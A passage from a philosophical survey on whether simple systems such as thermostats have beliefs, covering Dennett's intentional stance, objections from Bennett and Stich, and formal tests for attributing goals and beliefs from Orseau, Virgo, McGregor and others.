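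Dennett admits that this is a motley collection and that some of the descriptions are only metaphors. He declines to sort the things that really have beliefs from those we merely treat as if they had them, because he thinks the task would either never end or end in an arbitrary decision. He starts instead from the fact that the intentional strategy works on all of them, at least a little.

### The lectern that wants to stay put

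Dennett himself raises the problem that his theory might count everything as an intentional system. His example is the lectern in the room where he is speaking. One could treat it as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is. If that successful prediction makes the lectern an intentional system, then anything is one.

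Dennett excludes the lectern because the intentional stance gives us no new predictive power. Everybody already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and he chose the belief and the desire to fit. He could just as well have said that it hates the lecture room but believes the door is locked. The thermostat is a better case because its purpose and position limit the desires and beliefs we can sensibly attribute to it, and the resulting predictions vary with the circumstances. If someone opens a window in January, the thermostat will call for heat, and if someone then turns the lever down far enough, it will stop.

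The philosopher Mark Richard argued that Dennett had failed to solve the lectern problem, and that a theory of belief can't identify beliefs unless it can also rule out what isn't one. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) replies by emphasising the word "voluminously". He says that a single successful prediction counts for very little. People adopt the intentional stance because assuming that a system is rational lets them produce any number of predictions as needed, and the great majority of these turn out much better than chance. This answers the lectern objection but also weakens the case for the thermostat, because even if a thermostat switches thousands of times in a winter, anyone predicting it makes the same two predictions repeatedly.

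Excluding the lectern because we already knew what it would do also raises a problem, since what a predictor already knows varies from person to person. A householder may find it useful to think of the thermostat as wanting and believing things, while an engineer has no need to. Dennett agrees that it would be intolerable if something were a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. Robert Nozick had illustrated the problem by imagining Martians to whom human beings are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. The Martians calculate the movements of every particle on Wall Street and predict share prices days in advance, without treating anyone as having beliefs. The example seems to imply that, from their point of view, we have no beliefs.

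Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something perfectly objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials and the vibrations of his vocal cords as he speaks. But he could have placed the order with indefinitely many other movements and sounds, and the effect on the market would have been the same. The Martians have overlooked a real pattern unless they see what these different ways of placing the order have in common.

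Dennett then imagines a Martian and an Earthling competing to predict what will happen after a telephone call. They hear Mrs Gardner tell someone who is bringing the boss home to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating every turn and touch of the brakes, and the Earthling's success looks like magic to him. Dennett concludes that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work if they did is not up to them.

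### Adding senses and actions to the thermostat

So far the thermostat and the stockbroker are both intentional systems. Dennett explains the difference between them by starting with a simple thermostat and gradually improving it.

Dennett begins by allowing the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, for example that the room is too cold, that the boiler is on, and that it should turn on the boiler if it wants the room warmer. He then says this is too generous, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same control mechanism, connected to other instruments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. So he replaces the words with letters, and the thermostat can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K. Its links to the world are too limited to make its states about anything more definite.

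Dennett next gives the thermostat more ways of finding out about the temperature. It gets an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is. It also gets some knowledge of geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. The eye has to work for seeing things in general, which alone requires enormous complications inside the device.

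Dennett also has the thermostat choose the boiler's fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. The device can now reach the belief-like state that stands for "the room is cold" from a thermometer reading, a remark or a calendar, and can use it as a premise in reasoning about fuel or draughts.

As these connections accumulate, the device becomes less suitable for any job except heating a room. Dennett compares its states to a formal system, a set of statements whose terms have no fixed meaning, and asks how many interpretations would make all the statements true. "Nothing is both F and G" is true of hot and cold, full and empty, or fast and slow. If we add that people shiver when things are too G, and that things are usually G in Winnipeg in December, full and empty no longer fit, and neither do fast and slow. With enough additions, only one interpretation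 remains in practice, although others are always possible in principle. At that point, Dennett says, we credit the device with beliefs about heat and about this particular room, partly because we cannot imagine anywhere else it would work.

The constraint is mutual, because the enriched device can stay in one state and operate properly only in a very specific environment. If someone moves it to a different environment, its senses will register the change and put it into a different state. The device's organisation matches its surroundings so closely that people naturally say it represents them. Dennett holds that an internal feature is a representation because of its role in regulating the behaviour of an intentional system, so he can attribute beliefs to a system without first finding representations in it.

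Dennett says the simple thermostat's belief is about whichever boiler someone has attached it to. (Whether this gives the thermostat any meaning of its own is a separate dispute.) He thinks human beliefs depend on the same sort of fact. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth that is just like ours except for something nobody can detect, such as the chemical composition of what people there call water. If you changed places with your double overnight, you would notice nothing, and your beliefs about your boiler are about the one in your own cellar only because you have been living there. The simple thermostat would likewise register no difference if it were attached to a water tank or a train instead, whereas a person's substitute world would have to be an almost perfect copy.

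Dennett says there is "no magic moment" on the way from a simple device to one that really represents its surroundings. In his view, the simple thermostat already has a minimally demanding representation of the world, better thermostats have more demanding ones, household robots have still more demanding ones, and so on up to people. These are all differences of degree, but he adds that they are so great that understanding how a simple intentional system works inside gives very little help in understanding a complex one such as a human being.

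The enriched thermostat is a good argument against a sharp boundary between systems that have beliefs and systems that do not, but a weaker argument for placing the simple thermostat at the bottom of the scale of believers. A man can go bald gradually without any single hair making the difference, but a man who has lost no hair is not slightly bald. Dennett needs his predictive criterion to show that the simple thermostat is on the scale.

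### Proto-beliefs, "sorta" beliefs and panpsychism

Dennett agrees on much with people who make the proto-belief claim. He applies the same standard to thermostats and people, and he thinks that interpreting a thermostat raises the same problems as interpreting a person, in a much simpler form. In *Intentional Systems Theory* (2009), he places the thermostat at the lower limit of what the intentional stance covers.

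In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), Dennett recommends the word "sorta" for such cases. A simple device sorta believes things, much as some ancestors of the mammals were sorta mammals. He thinks we need no first true believer, just as biologists need no first mammal. The word is helpful but ambiguous. It could mean that a thermostat has a small belief, as a puddle is a small body of water, and only this reading supports the proto-belief claim. On the other reading, a sorta belief leads by gradual steps to beliefs but isn't one itself, just as an early ancestor of the mammals was not yet a mammal.

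The word "sorta" also fits a method that Dennett had described in 1971. When a theorist says that one part of a brain sends a message to another, something has to understand the message. Dennett calls this a loan of intelligence, which the theorist repays by finding a mechanism that does the job without understanding anything. McCarthy took out a very small loan when he described his thermostat as telling the furnace that the room was too cold, and a wire and a valve are enough to repay it. Explaining a person would involve many such loans. Parts that sorta understand their messages would be built from simpler parts that understand less, down to plain machinery that understands nothing. Dennett can therefore ascribe beliefs to simple devices without worry, because he never meant the ascription to be a full explanation of how they work.

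Unlike many defenders of proto-belief, Dennett attributes the thermostat's belief to the whole system rather than identifying it with the position of the coil. On his view, for the system to have this belief is for the best predictive interpretation of the system to include it.

R. A. Sharpe's article *Dennett's Journey Towards Panpsychism* appeared in 1989. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) answers it in a footnote, but only on whether he makes too much of prediction. His other work makes it fairly clear why he is not a panpsychist. He does not count everything as an intentional system. He excludes the lectern, for example, though his remarks about lightning leave the limits of the class somewhat unclear. More importantly, he defined intentional systems without reference to their consciousness, what they are made of or their moral standing. He thought it was much easier to decide whether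 a machine can be an intentional system than whether it can be conscious. His theory therefore does not support the claim that simple machines have experiences, since a thermostat could count as a believer by his standard without experiencing anything.

### Real patterns

Many critics take Dennett to be an instrumentalist, someone who thinks beliefs are only convenient fictions for making predictions. He had used the word about himself, but the philosopher Stephen Stich reports in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett later called this choice of word "a tactical error" and said he had always been a sort of realist.

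Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody could find by taking a chair apart, but it helps to predict whether the chair will tip over. He contrasts it with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains all the socks he has ever lost. That point is just as well defined, but it is of no use to science. Dennett suggests that if we call centres of gravity real and dismiss the lost sock centre, it is because centres of gravity help us to describe real forces.

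He then proposes that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone has noticed it. His example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, with ten black dots followed by ten white ones and so on. One could send it to somebody by listing the colours of all 900 dots, or by giving the rule and listing any dots that break it. As printing errors accumulate, the list of exceptions grows, and eventually the rule no longer makes the description shorter. In the same way, beliefs can be real even though people are not perfectly rational, provided that describing people in terms of beliefs still captures enough of what they do. When two different descriptions capture about equally much, according to Dennett, there may be no further fact about which one is right.

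The thermostat easily passes this test. Suppose someone records the room's temperature and the switch's position every minute for a day, which gives 1,440 switch positions. Given the temperatures and the starting position, one short rule reproduces them all: the switch is on below 19 degrees, off above 21, and otherwise stays as it was. This shows that the pattern is real, but not yet that it is a pattern of belief. "It wants the room at 20 degrees and acts on what it believes about the temperature" is no shorter than the rule, and it leaves out the thresholds. An engineer misses nothing by never thinking of the thermostat as having beliefs, unlike the Martians, who miss a great deal by never thinking of the stockbroker that way.

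Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to realism, and proposes a different test based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system clearly has the pattern, a short program can do the interpreting. This test may support realism about beliefs better than Dennett's account does, but it would not obviously exclude thermostats, because a three-line table is enough to translate a thermostat's states into McCarthy's three sentences.

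### Bennett's unity condition

Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts most of Dennett's theory but wants it to exclude thermostats. He asks why we should ever explain a movement by beliefs and desires when a chemical explanation would be deeper and more precise. Ignorance of the chemistry is one possible excuse, and Dennett sometimes relies on it. But much of Dennett's writing suggests that we need no excuse, since we can adopt whatever stance we like. Bennett thinks this attitude is why the theory includes thermostats.

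Bennett finds a better justification in the way beliefs and desires group together episodes that otherwise have little in common. An animal may look for food in many different ways, in response to various sights and smells. Bennett says it is not credible that a physiological account would find anything common to all these episodes and absent from behaviour unrelated to food. But someone who knows what the animal wants can predict that it will go after a rabbit one way or another. Under his unity condition, an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is legitimate only if it unifies behaviour that no single mechanism would unify.

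Bennett illustrates failure with a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. This may well get it food, but because one kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, there is no reason to mention what the creature wants or thinks. The case would be different if the situations in which it acted had in common only that it could do something to get food, and its movements only that they got it food. Because animals make mistakes, Bennett requires only that the situations resemble ones in which food is available, and that the movements would probably have worked in those.

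A simple thermostat fails the condition in the same way as the sea creature. Its contacts close whenever the air cools the coil enough, and this explains everything that a belief that the room is too cold could explain. Bennett requires variety in what a single creature does, and each thermostat has only one response, so McCarthy's point that the same beliefs fit thermostats with very different mechanisms doesn't help.

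Dennett himself had used a very similar idea in 1971 against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. Suppose an experimenter trains a mouse to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose, then moves the bar an inch further away. Everyone expects the mouse to take a fifth step, but if it had learned only a sequence of movements, it would jab its nose into empty air. The thermostat is like a mouse that has learned only the movements. When someone cuts the wires to the furnace, it closes its contacts just as before and does nothing else.

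Dennett's enriched thermostat, however, would probably pass Bennett's test, because a shivering guest, a spoken complaint and a date in December share no single stimulus, and ordering fuel and sealing a window share no single movement. Bennett and Dennett can therefore agree about complex systems, and both think the matter is one of degree, but they disagree about the simplest systems. Dennett had written that nothing without great internal complexity could be an intentional system "of any interest". Bennett points out that even where there are degrees, some things can "fall right off the bottom end", and he would say that a system without that complexity could not be a genuine intentional system at all.

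Bennett's argument is more convincing than Dennett's if calling something a believer is justified by what the description explains. His condition explains why the Martians are wrong about us and the engineer is right about the thermostat, while Dennett's test for real patterns does not. The condition is vague about intermediate cases, since a thermostat with two sensors needs only two mechanical rules, and Bennett doesn't say how many rules are too many. It also won't persuade someone who thinks a belief is an internal state with the right content. On that view, a device could have a belief even if it is so simple that we can explain what it does without mentioning the belief.

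### Stich's objection from ordinary belief

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, objects that the beliefs of intentional systems are not beliefs in the ordinary sense. An ideal intentional system believes what it ought to believe, including everything that follows from its other beliefs. People fall far short of this. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. This is a good explanation in terms of belief, but it makes no sense to say that an ideally rational system has made a mistake in reasoning.

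Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. In one, Dennett tries to minimise the difference by suggesting that descriptions in terms of belief break down when people are irrational, and that evolution ensures they rarely are. Stich answers that natural selection favours useful beliefs whether or not they are true. An animal that falls ill once and then believes everything resembling its last meal is poisonous will have many false beliefs, and may live longer because of them.

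At other times, Dennett concedes that we predict one another partly from what we have learned about human failings, but insists that we add this knowledge to a basic assumption of rationality. He had earlier been doubtful about building the failings into the theory itself, comparing this to adding a chess rule that allows a certain number of illegal moves. Stich prefers Dennett's concession because it is more flexible, but thinks the assumption of rationality is still the wrong place to start. He says that we measure other people against ourselves, and that we know we forget things and miscalculate.

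The disagreement is sharper over the simple thermostat, which meets the standard of ideal rationality better than the boy at the lemonade stand does. It would have at most one belief at a time, so it never forgets, miscalculates or contradicts itself. On Stich's own account, by contrast, to say that someone believes the room is cold is to say that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say so sincerely, and the similarity depends partly on what she would infer from it. A thermostat's state leads to no inferences, so on this account it is hard to see how it could be the belief that the room is cold.

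Stich also objects that Dennett gives too little weight to what happens inside a believer. Dennett had admitted that we would change our minds about some "people" if they turned out to be organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians. But the puppets would be just as predictable as before, so by his definition they would still be intentional systems. Stich concludes that the ordinary notion of belief, at least where we hold people responsible for what they do, involves more than predictability.

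Dennett defends his view by arguing that believers need not be alike inside. He imagines that Jacques shoots a man in Trafalgar Square, Sherlock arrests him, Tom reads about it in the *Times* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, but with such different histories and interests they are unlikely to share a single internal state. Stich replies that their states need only be similar enough for the purposes of the conversation. In 1994, Dennett compared belief with magnetism. People classified magnets by what they do long before physicists discovered the internal alignment that explains it, and he thinks a theory of belief should likewise start from behaviour and then look for the structure that produces it. He agrees that such a structure must exist, and that a brain full of sawdust could not sustain beliefs.

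Dennett also replies that he never intended to describe the everyday notion of belief with all its flaws. He wants a cleaner replacement that keeps the parts worth caring about, much as mathematicians replaced the informal idea of a step-by-step procedure with an exact definition. This reply protects the claim that thermostats have beliefs from Stich's examples, but it also changes what the claim means. Thermostats and people could both have beliefs in Dennett's improved sense, and that would still leave open whether a thermostat has even a little of what people ordinarily attribute to someone when they say that person believes the room is cold.

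## Mathematical tests for reading beliefs into a simple system

Dennett says that a believer must be reliably and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance, but he doesn't say how reliably or voluminously, so much is left to the judgement of whoever applies his theory. Several computer scientists and mathematicians have tried to replace this judgement with a calculation that would determine from a system's behaviour or inner workings whether one may treat it as having goals and beliefs. The thermostat is a good test case for these calculations because nobody disputes what it does.

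### Agent or device?

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways of describing a system. A "device" description gives a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" description gives a goal and assumes the system mostly does what best achieves it. One can describe any system either way, so they ask which description better fits a record of the system's behavior.

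Each kind covers a whole family of hypotheses. The device family contains many possible rules, and the agent family many possible goals, with some allowance for mistakes. The observer gives each hypothesis a starting weight and works out how probable it makes the recorded outputs. The weighted average of these probabilities is the family's score, M_d for devices and M_g for agents. If the observer starts with no preference between the families, Bayes' rule gives

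P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

For example, if the record is three times as probable under the agent family as under the device family, the probability that the system is an agent is 3/4.

One way to set the starting weights is to write each hypothesis as a computer program and give it the weight 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A hypothesis ten bits longer than another then starts with about a thousandth of its weight. This measures the kind of economy that McCarthy wanted from a belief predicate.

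Orseau and colleagues tried a simpler version on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Their device rules could depend only on the triangle's last move and what was in the square ahead. That gives 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are more than 10^14 possible rules. The agent family had four goals, one for each balloon. The scores below are negative natural logarithms, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 means one family makes the path about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

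| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

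Most of these verdicts agree with common sense. The direct path favours the agent description by more than 900 to 1. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the agent description still did better because the balloon was hard to reach. The path with a change of target counts as an agent's only if the agent family includes agents that switch goals. Without them, its score is 92.1, which favours the device description.

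The calculation allows only two options, device or agent, so it gives a 92% probability that the triangle on the random path is a device, even though neither family describes that path well. The agent family also did not include the goal of avoiding walls, so the wall-following experiment never tested that explanation, which a casual observer might give. Every agent hypothesis assumed that the triangle knew the map, so the experiments mainly tested for goals, although the general theory allows an agent to be mistaken about its surroundings and to learn.

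Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge", though they did not run the calculation on one. One can describe it as a device that starts heating when the temperature is below the setting, or as an agent that keeps the temperature close to the setting, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. A falling stone is clearly better described as a device, since the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The network that proposed moves for the go program AlphaGo is clearly better described as an agent. It only reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is very short.

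Suppose the agent and device descriptions of the thermostat both predict every switch correctly. The ratio between their scores then equals the ratio between their starting weights, however long anyone watches. If the descriptions are equally long, the formula keeps the probability that the thermostat is an agent at one half. If the device description is three bits shorter, the probability stays at one ninth. Evidence normally overwhelms the starting weights, but in boundary cases like this it never does, so the probability depends on the language the observer uses to write the descriptions. A change of language matters little for AlphaGo, but it could easily matter more than anything else for a thermostat.

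The margin around the setting slightly favours the device description. At 20 degrees, the furnace can be either on or off for the moment without violating the goal of keeping the room between 19 and 21. Orseau and colleagues' agents choose at random between equally good actions, so each minute inside the margin halves the probability of the record under this goal. The device rule predicts all those minutes correctly. An observer can restore the tie by changing the goal to "keep the room between 19 and 21 and switch as seldom as possible", but this makes the agent description longer.

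A more general difficulty is that a family containing every possible device also contains devices that work out the best action for a goal. Any agent can therefore be described as a device by adding a program of fixed length, and the agent description can never be favoured by more than that fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising hypotheses that take a long time to compute. But the penalty does not count the planning in agent descriptions, so everything may then look like an agent, and they propose doubling the penalty on the length of goals to compensate. The boundary therefore depends partly on how the observer sets the penalties. They accept this and call the result a subjective probability. Their formula is a precise version of the usefulness claim, and it does not establish whether a system has belief-like states independently of who describes it.

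### Reading a state as a degree of confidence

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), Virgo, Biehl and McGregor ask when we can treat a machine's internal state as a belief in the statistician's sense, meaning a probability distribution over something hidden that changes by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.

Their machine has a set of states, a set of inputs and a rule for which states can follow which. An interpretation adds a model of how the hidden thing changes and produces the inputs, and a map ψ that assigns each state a distribution over what is hidden. Suppose the machine is in state y, receives input s and moves to state y′. The interpretation is consistent if, for every hidden possibility h,

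ψ(h and s | y) = ψ(s | y) × ψ(h | y′).

The left side is the probability, judged from the old state, that the next input will be s and the hidden thing will then be in condition h. The right side is the probability of that input multiplied by the probability of h according to the new state. So the belief assigned to the new state must be the one a perfect Bayesian would reach from the old belief.

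In an invented example, simpler than those in the paper, a machine has one bit of memory. At each step, a sensor that is right 90% of the time reports whether the room is hot or cold, and the machine stores the report, overwriting the previous one.

Suppose first that the room is equally likely to be hot or cold at each step, regardless of its earlier states. The probability that the room is hot and the sensor reports "hot" is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The overall probability of a "hot" report is 0.5, so after such a report the room is hot with probability 0.45 / 0.5 = 90%. Earlier reports don't affect this probability. One can therefore read a stored "hot" as 90% confidence that the room is hot, and a stored "cold" as 90% confidence that it is cold, and the equation holds at every step.

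Now suppose that the room usually stays as it is, and changes with a chance of only 10% at each step. Starting from even odds, the first "hot" report still justifies 90% confidence. Before the second report, the probability that the room is hot is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, because it may have changed in the meantime. A second "hot" report raises this to

(0.82 × 0.9) / (0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1) ≈ 97.6%.

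But the bit is in the same state after two "hot" reports as after one, so it cannot record the difference.

No choice of percentages for the two states makes the machine a perfect reasoner about this room. A belief that stays the same after another "hot" report has to be at about 98.6% confidence that the room is hot, the level that confidence approaches over a long run of such reports. One "cold" report should then reduce that confidence to about 47%. The bit instead switches to "cold", which by the same reasoning has to mean about 98.6% confidence that the room is cold.

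The machine still has a consistent interpretation. Virgo and colleagues' equation involves only the machine's internal workings and the model that the interpreter attributes to it, and they deliberately allow beliefs that are consistent but wrong. An interpreter can therefore still read the bit as 90% confident by also attributing to the machine the false belief that the room starts afresh at each step. The bit doesn't determine the 90% figure either, which comes from facts about the sensor and the room that the machine does not store. Someone who thought the sensor was right only 70% of the time could just as consistently read the bit as 70% confident.

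Larger machines can also be read in several ways. One of Virgo and colleagues' examples keeps separate counts of two kinds of input, like someone recording heads and tails. It can be read as estimating the bias of a coin that might have any bias, or as deciding between two hypotheses, that the coin favours heads by three to one or that it favours tails by three to one. On the second reading, if the hypotheses start out equally likely, two more heads than tails means odds of nine to one that the coin favours heads. Both readings are consistent, and nothing in the machine's workings gives a reason to prefer one.

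Virgo and colleagues also prove that, under the same equation, a finite machine has only trivial interpretations if every state can follow every other on any input. In a trivial interpretation, all the machine's states stand for the same belief. The transitions need only be possible, however improbable. So if the one-bit machine stores the wrong report once in a million steps, its only exact interpretations are trivial. Real thermostats occasionally misfire, and so presumably do nerve cells. Virgo and colleagues expect similar equations to exist for approximate reasoning, but someone would then have to decide how much error is acceptable.

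A perfectly reliable thermostat has a consistent interpretation, though not the one McCarthy proposed. Suppose the state is the position of the contacts and the input is the temperature. Closed contacts can then stand for certainty that the room was too cold the last time it was outside the margin of 19 to 21 degrees. This belief should persist while the room is within the margin and change when the temperature rises above 21, which is how the contacts behave. Closed contacts cannot stand for certainty that the room is below 19 degrees, because they stay closed at 20.

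### Goals and beliefs from behaviour alone

McGregor and colleagues take an "as-if" approach to agency, which leaves open what a true agent is. They ignore the machine's internal states and consider only how it would respond to any series of inputs. A theorist who knows these responses attributes to the machine a teleo-environment, which is an imaginary environment that sometimes gives a signal of success. The environment represents what the machine believes, and the signal represents what it wants. The attribution is permissible if no other system could have a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The imaginary environment need not resemble the real one.

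By this standard, every system has some permissible beliefs and goals. For instance, if the system would succeed whatever it did, then all behaviour is equally good. A stricter test would require a goal for which the system's behaviour is the *only* best behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that such a goal exists for every deterministic system, meaning one whose behaviour involves no chance, and for no others. The theorist only has to imagine an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success impossible. So a thermostat might believe that success depends entirely on closing its contacts below 19 degrees, and Dennett's lectern might believe that success depends entirely on standing still.

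McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) say in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, the companion paper containing the proofs, that their work calls into question whether one can tell agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose. This is a fair challenge to anyone who looks for behaviour that only agents have. It is less damaging to a test that also counts the length of descriptions, because the goal of doing exactly what a thermostat does contains the thermostat's whole rule and so can't be a shorter description than the rule itself. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't rank permissible attributions, and they doubt that a goal of this kind would often help to explain anything.

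They also found that the attributed beliefs may not follow the evidence. Suppose only a system's first success counts. Its first move succeeds 90% of the time and takes it to place X, and otherwise fails and takes it to place Y. The system can't tell which place it is in. Action A would succeed in X, and action B would succeed in Y. The best policy is always to choose B, because a success in X would be the system's second. The simplest belief that would explain this choice is that the system is in Y, although it is nine times as likely to be in X. McGregor and colleagues call this kind of updating "value-laden filtering", because the attributed belief depends on both the inputs and the assumption that the system has not yet succeeded.

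They show that redefining success so that it happens at most once always yields another permissible attribution, whose beliefs update in the ordinary way. So we can't tell from the behaviour whether the system has a slanted belief or an ordinary belief and a slightly different goal. Attributions may fail altogether for systems with very little memory. In the absent-minded driver puzzle, the driver can't remember earlier junctions. The driver's best strategy is partly random, and no attribution that updates by value-laden filtering fits it.

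Belief in this sense differs considerably from human belief. McGregor and colleagues give the example of a person who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits but not that the number of biscuits squared is 49. Their framework cannot distinguish these two beliefs, because both describe the same situation.

### Thermostats as good regulators

In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." If this were true of thermostats, it would be a direct argument that they represent their surroundings. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues object that the original theorem covers only some good regulators and prove a different one that covers them all.

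The observer first chooses a "good set" of conditions, such as all those in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The device is a good regulator if it and the room can start in some combination of states from which they never leave the good set. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its inputs. Each belief is a set of conditions that the environment might be in, which is simpler than a probability distribution.

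Suppose, for example, that a thermostat set to 20 degrees closes its contacts at 19 and opens them at 21, and that the room never goes more than one degree past either point. The contacts will be closed only when the room is between 18 and 21 degrees, and open only when it is between 19 and 22. Closed contacts can be read as the belief that the room is between 18 and 21 degrees, and this belief will never be false.

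The theorem is very general partly because it requires so little. It allows trivial models, which is how Virgo and colleagues explain simulated creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model of anything. They say that the beliefs "belong to the observer as much as to the agent itself", and that the good set is not a physical property of the system. But they do think there is a real pattern in the system's behaviour that makes the interpretation possible.

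The observer also has to decide where the system ends. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues on purely philosophical grounds that whether something is an agent depends on this choice, and on what the observer counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. If the system is the thermostat, its environment is the room, but if the system is the whole heated house, the room's temperature is one of its own states and its environment is the weather. The regulator theorem applies in both cases, so the same equipment can have beliefs about the room or about the weather.

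Control engineers' theorem about "internal models" doesn't show that most household thermostats contain models of rooms, though it might seem to offer a way to find such models with less help from an observer. The theorem assumes that a controller no longer has to respond to what it is controlling once it has reached its target. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that this is false of a controller that corrects errors within a margin while its surroundings keep disturbing it, and most household thermostats work like that. Their paper, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, also shows that an internal model in the engineers' sense always supports a Bayesian interpretation, but a very simple one in which the inputs make no difference to the beliefs. A clock that runs in step with the tides without ever measuring the water would be an example.

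### "Beliefs" in the free-energy literature

The term "belief" is especially common in work on the free energy principle, a body of theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It began as a theory of the brain, but its proponents also apply it to physical systems that are not alive. In this literature, an internal state of a system corresponds to a probability distribution over states of the outside world, and that distribution is called a belief.

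Virgo and colleagues reconstruct how the theory finds this distribution. Across all the times when the system's boundary with the world is in a given condition, the system's internal state has an average value, and so does the state of the world outside. The theory matches these two averages and treats the internal state as a bell curve over external states, centred on the matching value. For example, if a thermostat's coil averages a certain angle and the room averages 18 degrees whenever the air touching the thermostat is in a certain condition, that angle would count as a belief that the room is at about 18 degrees. The method works only if the long-run statistics of the system and its surroundings are stable and the averages match unambiguously.

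The free-energy approach goes further than the usefulness claim in one respect. McGregor and colleagues point out that free-energy theorists usually look for a single privileged belief state tied to the system's actual or typical environment, whereas the other approaches allow many. The match between the coil and the room exists whether or not anyone finds it useful to mention. But that match is only a correlation between the coil and the room's temperature, which everyone already accepts. Calling the matching distribution a belief follows a convention in statistics, where, as Baltieri and colleagues note, "belief" commonly means any distribution updated by Bayes' rule. Virgo and colleagues do not know whether the free-energy distributions satisfy any consistency equation, even an approximate one.

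The proto-belief claim follows from this only if any state correlated with the world in this way is a belief. Nothing in the mathematics supports that premise, and Dretske would have rejected it, because he thought a bacterium's magnets could represent a direction without the bacterium believing anything.

### Rocks, walls and trivial beliefs

These methods all depend on mapping physical states to something else, and philosophers have long worried that such mappings are too easy to find. Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that any ordinary object, such as a rock, goes through the states of every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract machine. Searle claimed in 1990 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules' movements had the same structure as the program.

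Putnam's method also works for beliefs. Suppose the one-bit machine stores "hot", "cold", "cold" and "hot" in turn. A nearby rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so its states at those four moments, r1, r2, r3 and r4, are all different. We can then say that the rock believes the room is hot when it is in r1 or r4, and cold when it is in r2 or r3. Under this mapping, the rock has had the same beliefs as the machine. If belief requires only such a mapping, every object has any belief we choose to map onto its states.

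David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that going through the right sequence of states once is not enough. The system must also be one that would have gone through a different sequence if its inputs or earlier states had been different. If the second report had been "hot", the one-bit machine would have stored "hot", but the mapping gives no reason to think that the rock would have been in a "hot" state.

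Chalmers found that this requirement was not quite enough, because an object with a reliable clock and a dial that records its starting position could satisfy it for any automaton that takes no inputs. He therefore added that each of the many components of a complex program's state must correspond to a separate part of the object, and that these parts must affect one another as the program specifies. A wall almost certainly doesn't have parts that are causally connected in the way WordStar would require.

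This reply is convincing for word processors and brains, but it does much less to limit the beliefs one can attribute to very simple things. The one-bit machine has only one component, so the requirement about structure hardly restricts it, and Chalmers accepts that very simple automata are everywhere. An ordinary door has the same causal structure as the one-bit machine. It stays open or shut depending on how someone last pushed it, and a different last push would have left it in the other position. Under Virgo and colleagues' equation, one can consistently read an open door as 90% confident that the room is hot, if one also assumes that people usually open doors in hot rooms and shut them in cold ones.

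### What economy and prediction exclude

Requiring a mapping to be economical and to make predictions excludes the rock. After a thousand steps, the rock's mapping needs a thousand entries, while the one-bit machine's needs only two. The rock's mapping also predicts nothing, because nobody can write the next entry until the machine has stored its next report. McGregor and colleagues' all-purpose goals fail for a similar reason, because a theorist has to know exactly what the system will do before she can describe a goal of doing it.

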